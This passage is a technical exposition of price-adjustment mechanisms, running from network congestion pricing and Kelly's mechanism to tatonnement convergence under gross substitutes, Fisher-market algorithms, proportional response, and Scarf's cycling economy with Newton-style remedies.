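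On a real network, data keeps flowing while prices adjust, and a price can be a physical quantity. In FAST, a protocol from Low's group at Caltech, the price is the delay in a link's queue. When data arrives faster than the link can forward it, the queue grows at a rate proportional to the excess, so the price adjusts automatically. Each sender sets its rate to a constant divided by the total delay, just as our users ask for 6/p and 4/p.

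Low and Lapsley tested their procedure with a prototype running on two computers. Three senders started 40 seconds apart, and the links updated their prices every half second. The measured rates stayed close to the calculated optimum as senders came and went. When they doubled the weight of one sender's utility, that sender got twice as much bandwidth as each of the others. They also describe a later version in which links mark packets with a single bit, and users can estimate the total price of their route from these marks.

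Users do not have to pay these prices. If they do, they have a reason to choose the efficient rates, at least when they ignore their own influence on the price. When users don't pay, the prices are only control signals, and the scheme relies on software that responds as its designers intended.

### Delayed answers and all-or-nothing demand

Delay makes price adjustment less stable. Suppose the designer of the two-user link adjusts each price using the previous round's requests. Near equilibrium, the next price error is the current error minus 10s times the previous one, and the errors shrink to zero only if s is below 0.1, half the earlier limit. If the requests are five rounds old, the limit drops to about 0.028.

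Low and Lapsley's second theorem states that the rates still become efficient when users and links update at different times using old information, if the gaps between updates are bounded and the step is small enough. Karbowski (2002), in *Correction to Low and Lapsley's article "Optimization Flow Control, I"*, found an error that left the proof incomplete and proposed a repair. Low's book proves convergence from any starting point only for models without delay. For models with delay, it analyses only stability near the equilibrium. It also notes that a network may have more than one equilibrium if some senders react to lost packets and others to queueing delay.

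Utilities that are not concave cause a more basic failure. In the earlier example, two users each need exactly 6 of the link's 10 units for a service worth 12, so the designer can serve only one of them, for a total value of 12. At price p, the dual function is 2 × max(0, 12 − 6p) + 10p, which has a minimum of 20 at p = 2. The difference of 8 between this minimum and the best total value is called a duality gap. With a step of 0.1, the price can cycle forever through 2.1, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9. The users request nothing at 2.1 and 12 units in total at each of the other prices, so demand averages 10 units but never equals 10.

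Smaller steps would bring the price closer to 2 but would not correct the allocation. *Learning Anonymous Pricing for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) describes a similar problem for a seller with a fixed number of units and buyers who each want one. If many of the buyers' values lie in a narrow range, a price slightly below the right one can sell too many units, and a price slightly above it can sell none. The paper therefore measures how close the resulting allocation is to the best one.

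### Users who can answer only "more" or "less"

The price rule assumes that users can name the exact amount they want at each price. People often cannot, but they may know whether they want more or less than they have. Miyaoka, Urata and Inoue (2026), in *Sign Primal-Dual Gradient Dynamics for Supply-Demand Coordination under Binary Human Feedback*, show that this can be enough. Each buyer's amount rises at a fixed speed while they answer "more" and falls at the same speed while they answer "less". The supplier still adjusts the price according to excess demand.

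In the first stage of the proof, each buyer's amount reaches the level they would choose at the current price. In the second, their answers switch back and forth and keep the amount at that level as the price moves, so the price follows the same descent on the dual function as when buyers state exact demands. The proof covers quadratic utilities and requires that the amounts can change fast enough to keep up with the price. The required speed depends on how quickly each buyer's marginal value changes, so this result also needs a bound on the curvature of utilities.

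In a simulation, four buyers shared 7 units, though they ideally wanted 11.5 in total. With a speed of 30, every buyer completed the first stage within 0.123 seconds, under the predicted limit of 0.136, and the amounts then approached the efficient ones. With a speed of 3, the price moved too fast for two of the buyers to meet the condition. The proof assumes continuous time. In discrete rounds, the amounts keep jittering around their targets, and the size of that jitter is left to later work.

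Other recent work replaces price adjustment with learning. *Optimistic Learning for Communication Networks* (2025) treats networks whose utilities are unknown and keep changing, so the controller must choose each allocation before learning how good it is. In *Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities* (2026), a seller tries out prices for a fixed number of rounds to estimate customers' utility curves, then uses the estimates to set the best price for the seller. A designer who wants to maximize total value does not need these curves, because excess demand shows which way to move the price, but maximizing profit also requires knowing how demand changes with price.

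### Users who anticipate their effect on the price

So far, each user has treated the price as given. We saw earlier that user one can do better by asking for 5/p instead of 6/p, which lowers the price. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) calculates how much this behaviour can reduce total value.

They study a mechanism that Kelly proposed. Each user i names a payment w_i, the price is the sum of the payments divided by the capacity, and each user receives w_i/p units. If users take the price as given, the equilibrium is efficient. In our example, user one would pay 6 and user two would pay 4 whatever the price, so the price would be 1 immediately. A user who anticipates the effect of their own payment knows that paying more also raises the price of the units they were already getting. At a Nash equilibrium, every user who gets a share satisfies

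v_i′(x_i)(1 − x_i/C) = p,

where v_i′ is the user's marginal value. Users therefore act as if their marginal values were lower than they really are, by a fraction equal to their share of the capacity. A user with 1 percent of the link understates their marginal value by 1 percent, and a user with half of it by half. The loss comes from large users.

The two users' shares become 5.51 and 4.49 instead of 6 and 4, and the total value falls only from 16.30 to 16.25. The price falls much further, from 1 to 0.49, so the owner of the link loses about half the revenue.

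Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that the total value at equilibrium is always at least 75 percent of the maximum. First, they replace each utility with the straight line that has the same slope at that user's equilibrium share. This leaves the equilibrium unchanged, because the condition above depends only on slopes, and it can only make the ratio worse. So the worst case must have linear utilities. Set the capacity to 1 and the highest marginal value to 1, and let d be the share of the user who has it. The price is then 1 − d. Everyone else who gets a share has a marginal value of at least the price, so the total value is at least

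d + (1 − d)(1 − d).

This is smallest at d = ½, where it equals ¾. The maximum is 1, reached by giving the whole link to the first user. The bound is tight, because if one user values capacity at 1 per unit and a very large number of others value it at about ½, the first user takes half the link and the others share the rest, for a total of almost exactly ¾.

The theorem assumes at least two users, with concave, increasing and differentiable utilities that are not negative at a share of zero. Logarithmic utilities violate the last condition, so the theorem does not cover our example, although the loss there is small. The theorem also does not show that users will reach the equilibrium.

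The 75 percent bound extends to networks in which users make a separate payment for each link, but an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose every user needs both of two links, and one has more capacity than the other. If anyone pays for the larger link, some user is paying for capacity they cannot use and will gain by paying less. If nobody pays for it, nobody gets any of its capacity, and someone will gain by paying a tiny amount. Johari and Tsitsiklis restore an equilibrium by letting users request capacity for free on a link where nobody else pays. Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005) find in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply* that the loss can reach about 34 percent when supply can expand at a cost instead of being fixed.

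A different rule for converting payments into shares can bring the guarantee close to 100 percent. In *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026), Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis have each user submit one number, θ_i, and give out shares in proportion to θ_i^(1/a), where the designer chooses a between 0 and 1. Everyone pays the same price per unit. The total value at equilibrium is at least

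(1 + 2√a)/(1 + √a)²

of the maximum. At a = 1, this is Kelly's mechanism and the 75 percent bound. The guarantee is 89 percent at a = 0.25 and 94 percent at a = 0.1. Lower values of a reduce how much users gain by understating their marginal values. A user with half the capacity acts as if their marginal value were half its true level at a = 1, but 91 percent of it at a = 0.1. Some earlier mechanisms are fully efficient at equilibrium, and others use payments that make truthful answers optimal, but they charge different users different prices per unit.

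The guarantee approaches 100 percent as a approaches 0 but fails at a = 0, where the mechanism becomes an auction in which the highest bidders split the capacity equally. Caragiannis and colleagues give an example with n identical users, each of whom needs only 1/n of the capacity to get the maximum value. In one equilibrium, two users bid 1, the rest bid nothing, and the total value is 2 instead of n.

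Caragiannis and colleagues also simulated users who choose their bids with a learning algorithm. When users had similar utilities, the choice of a made little difference. In one test with ten users and linear utilities, one user valued the capacity between 0.9 and 1 and the others at no more than 0.1. The average total value was 0.92 at a = 0.1 but only 0.50 at a = 1, where the best possible average was about 0.95. The result at a = 1 is well below the bound of 75 percent of the maximum, but that bound holds only at equilibrium, and the average probably includes many rounds before the learners got close to one.

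## Price adjustment in whole economies: gross substitutes and speed

For the shared link, excess demand was the negative of the slope of a convex function, so adjusting the price was a form of gradient descent. That argument usually fails for a whole economy because people pay for what they buy by selling what they own, so a change in prices also changes their wealth.

Suppose a farmer owns 10 units of grain and wants grain and milk in equal amounts. When each costs 1, the farmer sells 5 units of grain and buys 5 units of milk. If the price of grain rises to 2, the farmer's wealth doubles to 20, which is enough for 6.67 units of each good. The farmer then sells only 3.33 units of grain, which worsens the shortage that the designer raised the price to relieve.

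### Prices that move along a circle

In the continuous-time version of tatonnement, each price changes at a rate equal to that good's excess demand:

dp/dt = z(p).

Since only relative prices matter, any multiple of an equilibrium price list p* is also an equilibrium. The sum of the squared prices changes at the rate 2p · z(p), which is zero by Walras's law. With two goods, prices therefore move along an arc of a circle, and with three goods they move on a sphere.

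Take an economy of two people with Cobb-Douglas utilities. Each owns one unit of a different good and spends half of their income on each good. The excess demands are

z₁ = (p₂ − p₁)/(2p₁) and z₂ = (p₁ − p₂)/(2p₂),

so the markets clear when the two prices are equal. Starting from prices of 7 and 1, whose squares add up to 50, the process moves along the circle to 5 and 5:

| p₁ | p₂ | z₁ | z₂ | Squared distance to (5, 5) | Value of the shortage |
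|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.00 | 1.00 | −0.43 | 3.00 | 20.00 | 3.00 |
| 6.50 | 2.78 | −0.29 | 0.67 | 7.16 | 1.86 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 2.58 | 1.13 |
| 5.50 | 4.44 | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

This price adjustment converges, but it is not gradient descent, so its convergence needs a different explanation. If z₁ and z₂ were the slopes of a single function, the effect of p₂ on z₁ would equal the effect of p₁ on z₂. But the first effect is 1/(2p₁) and the second is 1/(2p₂), which differ whenever the prices do.

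### Why gross substitutes guarantee convergence

Goods are gross substitutes if raising the price of one increases the demand for all the others. In the weak version, demand for the others may also stay the same. The two-person economy satisfies the strict version, because a higher price for one person's good makes that person richer, and they spend half of the extra income on the other good.

Block, Arrow and Hurwicz (1959), in *On the Stability of the Competitive Equilibrium, II*, proved that if all goods are gross substitutes, tatonnement converges from any starting prices. Negishi (1962), in *The Stability of a Competitive Economy*, a survey of the subject, called this the most important of the results then known. The proof depends on one inequality. At any prices p that are not proportional to p*,

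p* · z(p) > 0.

This means that the excess demands at non-equilibrium prices have a positive total value at the equilibrium prices p*. With two goods, the relatively underpriced one is in shortage and the other is in surplus, and by Walras's law the shortage and the surplus have the same value at the current prices. At p*, the underpriced good is worth relatively more and the other relatively less, so the shortage is worth more than the surplus.

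For more goods, we measure each good in units that cost 1 at p* and number the goods from cheapest to most expensive at p. Then p* is a list of ones, so p* · z(p) is the sum of the excess demands, which we call S. Starting with every price equal to p₁, where all markets clear and S is zero, we raise all prices except the first to p₂, then all except the first two to p₃, and so on until the prices reach p. We need to show that S increases whenever prices move.

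Consider a stage that raises the common price of the dearer goods from s to s′. The price p_l of each cheaper good l stays the same, while its excess demand changes by Δz_l. Let Z and Z′ be the total excess demand for the dearer goods before and after. Walras's law holds at both sets of prices, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

s(Z′ − Z) = −Σ p_l Δz_l − (s′ − s)Z′.

The change in S is Z′ − Z plus the sum of the Δz_l, so

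ΔS = Σ (1 − p_l/s) Δz_l − ((s′ − s)/s) Z′.

The gross substitutes assumption determines the sign of both terms. Each Δz_l is positive because other prices have risen, and p_l is at most s, so the first term cannot be negative. Z′ is negative because every market would clear if all prices were s′, and lowering the prices of the cheaper goods from s′ reduces demand for all the more expensive ones. So ΔS is positive.

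For example, suppose three people each own one unit of a different good and spend a third of their income on each good. To get from prices (1, 1, 1) to (1, 2, 4), we first raise the second and third prices to 2, then raise the third to 4. S rises from 0 to 0.33 and then to 1.08.

Convergence now takes one line. The squared distance from p to p* changes at the rate

2(p − p*) · z(p) = 2p · z(p) − 2p* · z(p) = −2p* · z(p),

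because p · z(p) is zero by Walras's law. The distance therefore keeps falling until the prices are proportional to p*. It also follows that relative equilibrium prices are unique, since a second equilibrium would have z(p) = 0 and violate the inequality. The prices may even adjust at different speeds, if we divide each good's squared price gap by its speed before adding them up.

*Stability of Equilibrium and the Value of Positive Excess Demand* (McKenzie, 1960) extended global convergence to weak gross substitutes with a new Lyapunov function, the value of positive excess demand. This value is in the last column of the table above, and it also falls at every step.

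### Other economies that settle

Gross substitutes is a strong assumption. Cole and Fleischer suggest that markets for raw materials, energy, airline seats and toll roads may satisfy it. A broad enough market will violate the assumption, because it will include pairs such as bread and jam, where a higher price for one reduces demand for both.

*Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) lists other conditions sufficient for price adjustment to converge to equilibrium: the economy has only two goods, it has only one consumer, or nobody trades at equilibrium.

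- With two goods, only one relative price can move. It rises when the first good is short and falls when that good is in surplus, so it stops at the first equilibrium it meets. There may be several equilibria, as in Walras's market with three crossings, and the starting price determines which one the process reaches.
- If nobody trades at p*, everyone's best choice there is to keep what they own. At other prices they can still afford to do so, so anyone who chooses a different bundle must prefer it and could not have afforded it at p*. Adding up over everyone gives p* · z(p) > 0 again, without any assumption about substitutes.
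- A single consumer has nobody to trade with, so the same argument applies.

Scarf adds an unpublished result of his own for consumers who have the same homogeneous utility, so doubling a bundle doubles its value. These consumers all buy goods in the same proportions, so together they behave like one consumer who owns everything. Negishi's list also includes economies with a "dominant diagonal", where a good's own price affects its excess demand more than all the other prices together. Outside such cases, prices can cycle forever, as Scarf's examples show.

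A designer who expects only small disturbances might settle for local stability, meaning that prices return to equilibrium if they start close enough to it. With the price of one good fixed, an equilibrium is locally stable if, for every small change in the other prices, multiplying each good's price change by its change in excess demand and adding the results gives a negative total. *Equilibrium Stability and Uniqueness with a Large Number of Commodities* (2026) uses this test for patient consumers who trade a large number of future goods. Negishi warns that a local test can mislead when there are several equilibria, because the process may always reach one of them even though none attracts all the prices around it.

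### Fixed budgets and the number of rounds

A designer cannot tell from a differential equation how many rounds to expect. Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1960 that price adjustment in discrete rounds converges if the step is small enough, but choosing that step required information about the whole market.

Most later work on speed uses the Fisher market, named after the economist Irving Fisher. Each buyer has a fixed budget of money and wants only goods, and each seller has a fixed supply of one good and wants only money. A price change therefore cannot make a buyer richer, so the farmer's problem does not arise. Our two users of the shared link form a Fisher market with one good, because they ask for 6/p and 4/p units at price p and so always spend 6 and 4.

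Cole and Fleischer (2008), in *Fast-Converging Tatonnement Algorithms for One-Time and Ongoing Market Problems*, gave the first proof that independent price adjustments can converge quickly. The seller of good i uses the rule

p_i ← p_i (1 + λ_i min{1, z_i/w_i}),

where w_i is the supply and λ_i is a step size. The price changes by a percentage that depends on excess demand as a share of supply, and it can at most double in a round.

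On the shared link, with λ = 1 and a starting price of 2, the users ask for 5 of the 10 units. Cole and Fleischer's rule halves the price and reaches equilibrium in one round, compared with about five for the earlier rule. The difference is greater from a starting price of 0.05, where the earlier rule overshot badly. Cole and Fleischer's rule raises the price to 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then the equilibrium price of 1.

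Each seller needs to know only the price, demand and supply of their own good, plus an upper bound E on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 percent. The step must be no larger than 1/(2E − 1), so a bound of 2 allows a step of one third. Sellers may update at different times. If the goods are weak gross substitutes, the number of rounds needed to bring every price within a proportional error δ grows as

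(1/(αβλ)) × log(initial error/δ).

Here λ is the smallest step, and β measures how strongly demand responds to wealth. For each good, some share of the spending comes from money buyers already had rather than from selling goods, and α is the smallest such share. It equals 1 in a Fisher market. In an economy where people hold little money, doubling every price except that of money barely affects demand, so excess demand is a weak signal of how far prices are from equilibrium. Cole and Fleischer prove that some markets need this many rounds. The bound does not grow with the number of goods or buyers.

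Sellers who do not know E can start with a step of one half and reduce it over time, but this roughly squares the number of rounds. If buyers' reported demand can be wrong by a small percentage, prices still converge to the range between the equilibrium prices for the lowest and highest reports.

Cole and Fleischer also analyse an "ongoing" market, in which people trade every day while prices are still adjusting. Sellers keep warehouses that absorb unsold goods and cover shortages, and set prices to move their stock towards a target level. Prices and stocks both converge, though more slowly. This partly answers Hayek's objection about speed. Later work on Fisher markets found that tatonnement stays close to the equilibrium prices as long as the equilibrium changes slowly.

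### Complements, and gradient descent again

The proof for gross substitutes does not cover bread and jam. In 2013, Cheung, Cole and Devanur found that in many Fisher markets tatonnement is a form of gradient descent after all. The function that it descends is

φ(p) = Σ p_j + Σ [b_i log v_i(p) − b_i],

where the supply of each good is one unit, b_i is buyer i's budget and v_i(p) is the highest utility the buyer can afford. Suppose buyer i buys x units of a good and its price rises slightly. The buyer's purchasing power falls by x times the increase, which is a fraction x/b_i of the budget for each unit of increase. With a homogeneous utility, log v_i falls by the same fraction, and multiplying by b_i leaves x. The slope of φ is therefore supply minus demand, as it was for the shared link. The function is convex whether goods are substitutes or complements.

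Minimizing φ gives the equilibrium prices. The corresponding problem for allocations is to maximize the sum of b_i log u_i, where u_i is buyer i's utility, so the equilibrium allocation is proportionally fair with budgets as weights.

The speed depends on how easily buyers can replace one good with another. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) utility,

u = (Σ a_j x_j^ρ)^(1/ρ),

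where a_j measures how much the buyer likes good j. At ρ = 1 the utility is linear and the goods are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0 it becomes Cobb-Douglas, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it becomes "Leontief", meaning that the buyer wants goods in fixed proportions, like the farmer.

Suppose one buyer likes two goods equally and ρ = −1. The buyer's spending on each good is then proportional to the square root of its price. If each new price equals what the buyer just spent on that good, a price ratio of 16 to 1 becomes 4 to 1, then 2 to 1, then 1.41 to 1. With ρ = 0.5, spending on each good is inversely proportional to its price, so the same rule turns 16 to 1 into 1 to 16 and back again, forever. Substitutes therefore need a smaller price adjustment at each step.

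*Multiplicative Gradient Method for Log-Homogeneous Optimization* (Chu and Li, 2026) derives the rates for complements and substitutes from a single framework, and they match rates that earlier researchers had proved separately. The rule multiplies each price by demand over supply for complements, and by that ratio raised to the power 1 − ρ for substitutes. Up to constants, each round multiplies the error by ρ/(ρ − 1) for complements and by ρ for substitutes. The table adds the Cobb-Douglas case, which takes one round.

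| ρ | Goods | Error left after each round | Rounds to cut the error by 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | strong complements | 90% | 44 |
| −1 | complements | 50% | 7 |
| 0 | Cobb-Douglas | 0% | 1 |
| 0.5 | substitutes | 50% | 7 |
| 0.9 | strong substitutes | 90% | 44 |

These rates assume that all buyers have the same ρ and, for substitutes, that whoever sets the prices knows it. Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald (2023), in *Tâtonnement in Homothetic Fisher Markets*, cover any continuous homogeneous utilities, which may differ between buyers. After T rounds, the error is of order

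(1 + e²)/T,

where e is the largest price elasticity of "Hicksian" demand. Hicksian demand is the cheapest bundle that gives a buyer a fixed level of utility. Ordinary elasticity shows how much purchases change when prices do, but not how much utility changes, and φ depends on utility. With Hicksian demand, the researchers can bound the change in the cost of a unit of utility, and so the change in φ.

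For Leontief buyers, who never substitute, e is 0 and the rate is 1/T. This is much slower than the CES rates, since each halving of the error doubles the total number of rounds needed. For linear buyers, e is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Why linear utilities make prices oscillate

A buyer with linear utility spends everything on the goods that offer the most value per dollar. When two goods offer almost the same value per dollar, a tiny price change can move the whole budget from one to the other. Nan, Gao and Kroer (2024), in *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets*, give an example in which the only buyer has a budget of 1 and values two goods equally. One unit of each good is available, so both equilibrium prices are 0.5.

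Suppose the step is 0.01 and prices start at 0.50 and 0.51. The buyer spends the whole budget on the first good and asks for 2 units of it. Excess demand is +1 for the first good and −1 for the second, so the prices become 0.51 and 0.50. The buyer then switches to the second good, and the prices return to where they started. A smaller step makes the cycle smaller but does not end it, because φ has a kink at its minimum and its slope does not shrink as prices approach equilibrium.

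Nan and colleagues prove that prices nevertheless get close. With a small enough fixed step η, and starting prices that are not too low, the squared distance to equilibrium after t rounds is at most

(1 − 2ηa)^t × (initial squared distance) + c,

where a is a positive constant that depends on the market, and c shrinks to zero with the step. The first term falls by a fixed percentage each round, and the second is the size of the region in which prices may keep cycling. To bring the squared distance below ε, the designer needs a step roughly proportional to ε and about (1/ε) log(1/ε) rounds. Steps that shrink over time lead to the exact equilibrium prices. The theorem holds however buyers choose between equally good goods, and a similar one covers buyers who keep their money when prices exceed their values.

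The safe step depends on the smallest budget and on the buyers' valuations, which are private. In the one-buyer example, it must be below 1/32. The bound is also very loose in that example. At a step of 0.01, c is about 4.7, while the true squared distance is 0.0001. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error changes with the step than for predicting the size of the error. In simulations, including one that used film ratings as valuations, larger steps approached equilibrium faster but ended further from it, as the theorem suggests.

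Chen, Jiang and So (2025), in *Accelerated Price Adjustment for Fisher Markets with Exact Recovery of Competitive Equilibrium*, use a faster rule. They smooth out the kink and then apply accelerated gradient descent, a standard method that extrapolates from the last two price lists. This reduces the number of rounds from about 1/ε to about 1/√ε, ignoring logarithms, or from roughly 10,000 to 100 when ε = 0.0001. In their experiments, the method took about a quarter as many rounds as the alternatives.

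Chen and colleagues also add a final calculation that turns nearly correct prices into exact ones, so the process finishes in a finite number of steps. It solves the equilibrium conditions, which include the buyers' budgets and valuations, so it suits someone computing an equilibrium from known data better than a designer who can only post prices and observe demand.

### Buyers who adjust their spending

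In proportional response, nobody sets prices. Each buyer divides their budget among the goods, and each good is divided among buyers in proportion to what they spent on it, as in Kelly's mechanism for the shared link. In the next round, a buyer with a linear utility divides their budget in proportion to the utility each good just provided.

In the example where tatonnement cycles, the buyer might begin by spending 0.2 on one good and 0.8 on the other. As the only buyer, they receive one unit of each good. They value the two equally, so in the next round they spend 0.5 on each, which gives the equilibrium prices.

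With two buyers the change is more gradual. Suppose there are two goods and each buyer has a budget of 1 and a different favourite. Each values their favourite at 2 per unit and the other good at 1. If they start by splitting their budgets equally between the goods, the share each spends on their favourite rises from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94, and approaches 1. At equilibrium, each buyer gets all of their favourite good.

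Buyers need to know only their own utility and what they just received, and sellers only add up payments. There is no step size to choose, so nobody needs a bound on elasticity. The goods allocated never exceed the supply, whereas in tatonnement demand matches supply only once the process converges.

In *Dynamics of Distributed Updating in Fisher Markets*, Cheung, Cole and Tao (2018) analysed a damped version of the process for buyers with CES utilities. The error falls by a fixed percentage per round, unless some buyers have linear or Leontief utilities, in which case it is of order 1/T after T rounds.

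The same three researchers extended the process to gross substitutes in 2025. Cheung, Cole and Tao (2025), in *Proportional Response Dynamics in Gross Substitutes Markets*, no longer require homogeneous utilities, so φ is not available for the proof. In their rule, a buyer works out the prices at which the last bundle would have been their best choice, and spends what that bundle would have cost at those prices. For a buyer with budget b, the spending on good j is

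b × x_j u_j / Σ x_k u_k,

where x_j is the amount just received and u_j is the value of a little more of it. Prices and allocations both converge to equilibrium. The average of the prices over T rounds approaches the equilibrium prices at a rate of 1/T, but there is no proven rate for the prices in the latest round.

The 2025 paper also returns to economies in which people's income comes from selling what they own. Each person keeps their sales revenue in an account and spends a fixed fraction of it each round. The allocations again converge to a competitive equilibrium.

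## When price adjustment cycles, and the extra information that stops it

The farmer in the last section sells less grain when its price rises, which makes a shortage worse. Scarf constructed an economy in which everyone behaves this way. In it, the usual rule of raising the price of any good in shortage makes prices cycle without ever reaching equilibrium.

### Three people and three goods

Each person owns one unit of one good and wants two goods in equal amounts:

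| Person | Owns | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one unit of good 1 | min(x₁, x₂) |
| 2 | one unit of good 2 | min(x₂, x₃) |
| 3 | one unit of good 3 | min(x₃, x₁) |

The utility min(x₁, x₂) is the smaller of the two amounts, so extra units of one good are worthless without the other. Person 1 has p₁ to spend and ends up with p₁/(p₁ + p₂) units of goods 1 and 2, which means selling the remaining p₂/(p₁ + p₂) units of good 1. The only buyer is person 3, who asks for p₃/(p₃ + p₁) units. Excess demand for good 1 is therefore

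z₁ = p₃/(p₃ + p₁) − p₂/(p₁ + p₂) = p₁(p₃ − p₂) / [(p₁ + p₂)(p₁ + p₃)].

Rotating the goods gives the other two:

z₂ = p₂(p₁ − p₃) / [(p₂ + p₃)(p₂ + p₁)]

z₃ = p₃(p₂ − p₁) / [(p₃ + p₁)(p₃ + p₂)]

All three excess demands are zero only when the prices are equal. But good 1 is in shortage whenever good 3 costs more than good 2, whatever the price of good 1. Raising that price makes person 3 buy less of good 1, but it also makes person 1, like the farmer, sell less of it.

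At prices of 1.2, 1 and 1, only good 1 is mispriced, yet its market clears because person 1 sells 0.45 units and person 3 buys 0.45. The mispricing instead causes a shortage of 0.045 units of good 2 and an equal surplus of good 3. A designer who follows excess demand therefore raises the price of good 2, lowers the price of good 3 and leaves the price of good 1 unchanged.

Under the continuous rule dp/dt = z(p), two quantities never change. One, as in any economy, is the sum of the squared prices. The other is the product p₁p₂p₃, which changes at the rate

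p₂p₃z₁ + p₁p₃z₂ + p₁p₂z₃.

If we put the three terms over a common denominator and factor out p₁p₂p₃, the numerators are p₃² − p₂², p₁² − p₃² and p₂² − p₁², which sum to zero.

Suppose the squared prices add up to 3. The equilibrium is then (1, 1, 1), with a product of 1, and every other point on the sphere has a smaller product. If prices start at (1.4, 0.8, 0.632), the product is 0.708 and remains 0.708, so they can never reach equilibrium. The table follows them for a third of a loop:

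| p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.400 | 0.800 | 0.632 | −0.05 | 0.19 | −0.13 |
| 1.169 | 1.169 | 0.519 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 0.708 | 1.413 | 0.708 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 0.632 | 1.400 | 0.800 | −0.13 | −0.05 | 0.19 |

At the start, good 3 is the cheapest good and its price is still falling. The last row has the same three prices as the first, each shifted by one good. The pattern therefore repeats twice more before the prices return to their starting values, and each price keeps swinging between 0.52 and 1.41 forever.

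Adjusting in separate rounds makes matters worse, because relative prices then spiral outwards. With a step of s, each round adds s² times the sum of the squared excess demands to the sum of the squared prices. It also lowers the product of the prices, because their percentage changes add up to zero (a 10 percent rise and a 10 percent fall, for example, multiply to 0.99). Fixing the price of good 3 at 1 and adjusting only the other two does not stop the cycling. Scarf found that p₁p₂ multiplied by e raised to the power −(p₁² + p₂²)/2 then stays constant, so prices again follow a closed loop.

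People who want goods in fixed proportions and own only one good are extreme cases, so Scarf also built examples with smooth utilities and more mixed endowments. He kept the rotation among the three people and examined how a small rise in a good's price affects excess demand for that good near equilibrium. In the economy above, the effect is zero, and the loops neither grow nor shrink. If the effect is positive, as it can be when people are large sellers of what they consume, a tiny error in prices grows, and prices can settle into a fixed cycle. These examples did not depend on finely tuned numbers, and Scarf concluded that instability is "a relatively common phenomenon".

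### How to interpret the cycles

Scarf suggested three interpretations. First, the model may be realistic, in which case actual markets could cycle. This might explain part of the business cycle, although showing that would require an example with production as well as trade. Second, the price rule may be wrong, since it leaves out saving, interest and everything else that links one day to the next. Third, the tastes and endowments in his examples may not occur in reality, in which case economists should assume that people are more alike. In support of the third interpretation, he noted that prices always converge if everyone has the same utility and endowment.

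Rational behaviour alone does not make people alike enough to guarantee that price adjustment converges. Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gerard Debreu proved theorems about which excess demands an economy can have. Herings (2000), in *Universally Stable Adjustment Processes*, summarizes them as claiming that basically any function satisfying Walras's law is the excess demand function of some economy.

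Prices can be represented as points on a sphere, with excess demand as an arrow at each point showing where the rule moves prices next. Walras's law requires only that the arrows be tangent to the sphere. As long as no price gets too close to zero, almost any continuous pattern of such arrows can be produced by some group of utility-maximizing agents, including patterns that move prices in loops or along much less regular paths. A designer who knows only that agents maximize utility therefore cannot expect tatonnement to converge without some further restriction, such as gross substitutes.

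### Steering with derivatives

A designer, unlike a market, can choose a different rule. Smale (1976), in *A convergent process of price adjustment and global newton methods*, adapted Newton's method for solving equations. In its simplest form, the rule is

dp/dt = −(∇z)⁻¹ z,

where one price stays fixed at 1 and ∇z is the matrix of derivatives, which records how each excess demand responds to each price. The rule picks the price changes that would shrink every excess demand by the same percentage. Excess demands then decay exponentially, halving every 0.69 units of time, and the sum of their squares serves as a Lyapunov function.

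At prices of 1.2, 1 and 1, the designer sees a shortage of 0.045 units of good 2. The designer also knows from the derivatives that raising the price of good 1 slightly would increase excess demand for good 2 by 0.207 per unit of price and leave excess demand for good 1 unchanged. The designer therefore lowers the price of good 1 by 0.045/0.207, or 0.22, which brings it to 0.98. A second round brings it to 0.9998. Tatonnement would have left the price of good 1 unchanged at first, because there was no excess demand for that good.

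Goeree and Lindsay, in *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium*, give a proof that Newton's process converges in Scarf's economy from any starting prices. They assume that ∇z is always invertible, but this fails when prices are very lopsided. At prices of 0.1, 3 and 1, the simple Newton formula raises the price of good 2 further. Smale's general version avoids this by reversing direction wherever the determinant of ∇z changes sign.

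According to Herings, the general version converges for almost any economy, but only if some of the starting prices are close enough to zero, and it can fail from a whole region of other starting prices. Two later processes, one by Kazuya Kamiya and one by Gerard van der Laan and Dolf Talman, converge from almost all starting prices. Herings uses a single fixed-point theorem to explain why all three converge. The theorem guarantees a connected set of points leading from the start to an equilibrium, though following this path can mean moving backwards for a while.

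With ten goods, there are nine relative prices and nine independent excess demands, but 81 derivatives of those demands with respect to the prices. Buyers who answer only demand queries do not report derivatives, so the designer would have to estimate them by changing each price slightly and observing how demand changes. This takes nine extra price lists per step.

### Why the derivatives are hard to avoid

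Saari and Simon (1978), in *Effective Price Mechanisms*, asked whether a rule could use less information than Newton's method and still make prices converge to an equilibrium in every exchange economy. They considered rules that set price changes, continuously or in rounds, using excess demands and their derivatives. They found that such a rule needs almost as much information as Newton's method. With ten goods, it needs nearly all of the 81 derivatives, even if prices start close to equilibrium.

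Jordan, whose uniqueness theorem for the competitive mechanism we discussed earlier, later studied price adjustment rules that resemble ordinary markets. These rules respond continuously to demand and leave a good's price unchanged whenever its own market clears. He proved that with three or more goods, no such rule is locally stable in every economy that has a unique equilibrium.

With three goods, there are two relative prices, so each pair of prices is a point on a flat map. Suppose that good 1 has a small shortage and good 2 has none, so a continuous adjustment rule may move only the price of good 1. Depending on the economy, equilibrium could lie in any direction on the map. If the economy changes gradually until that direction has turned through a full circle, the rule cannot switch between raising and lowering the price without stopping in between, at prices that are not an equilibrium.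 It must therefore move the price the same way throughout, and Jordan showed that no continuous rule restricted like this can be stable in all of these economies.

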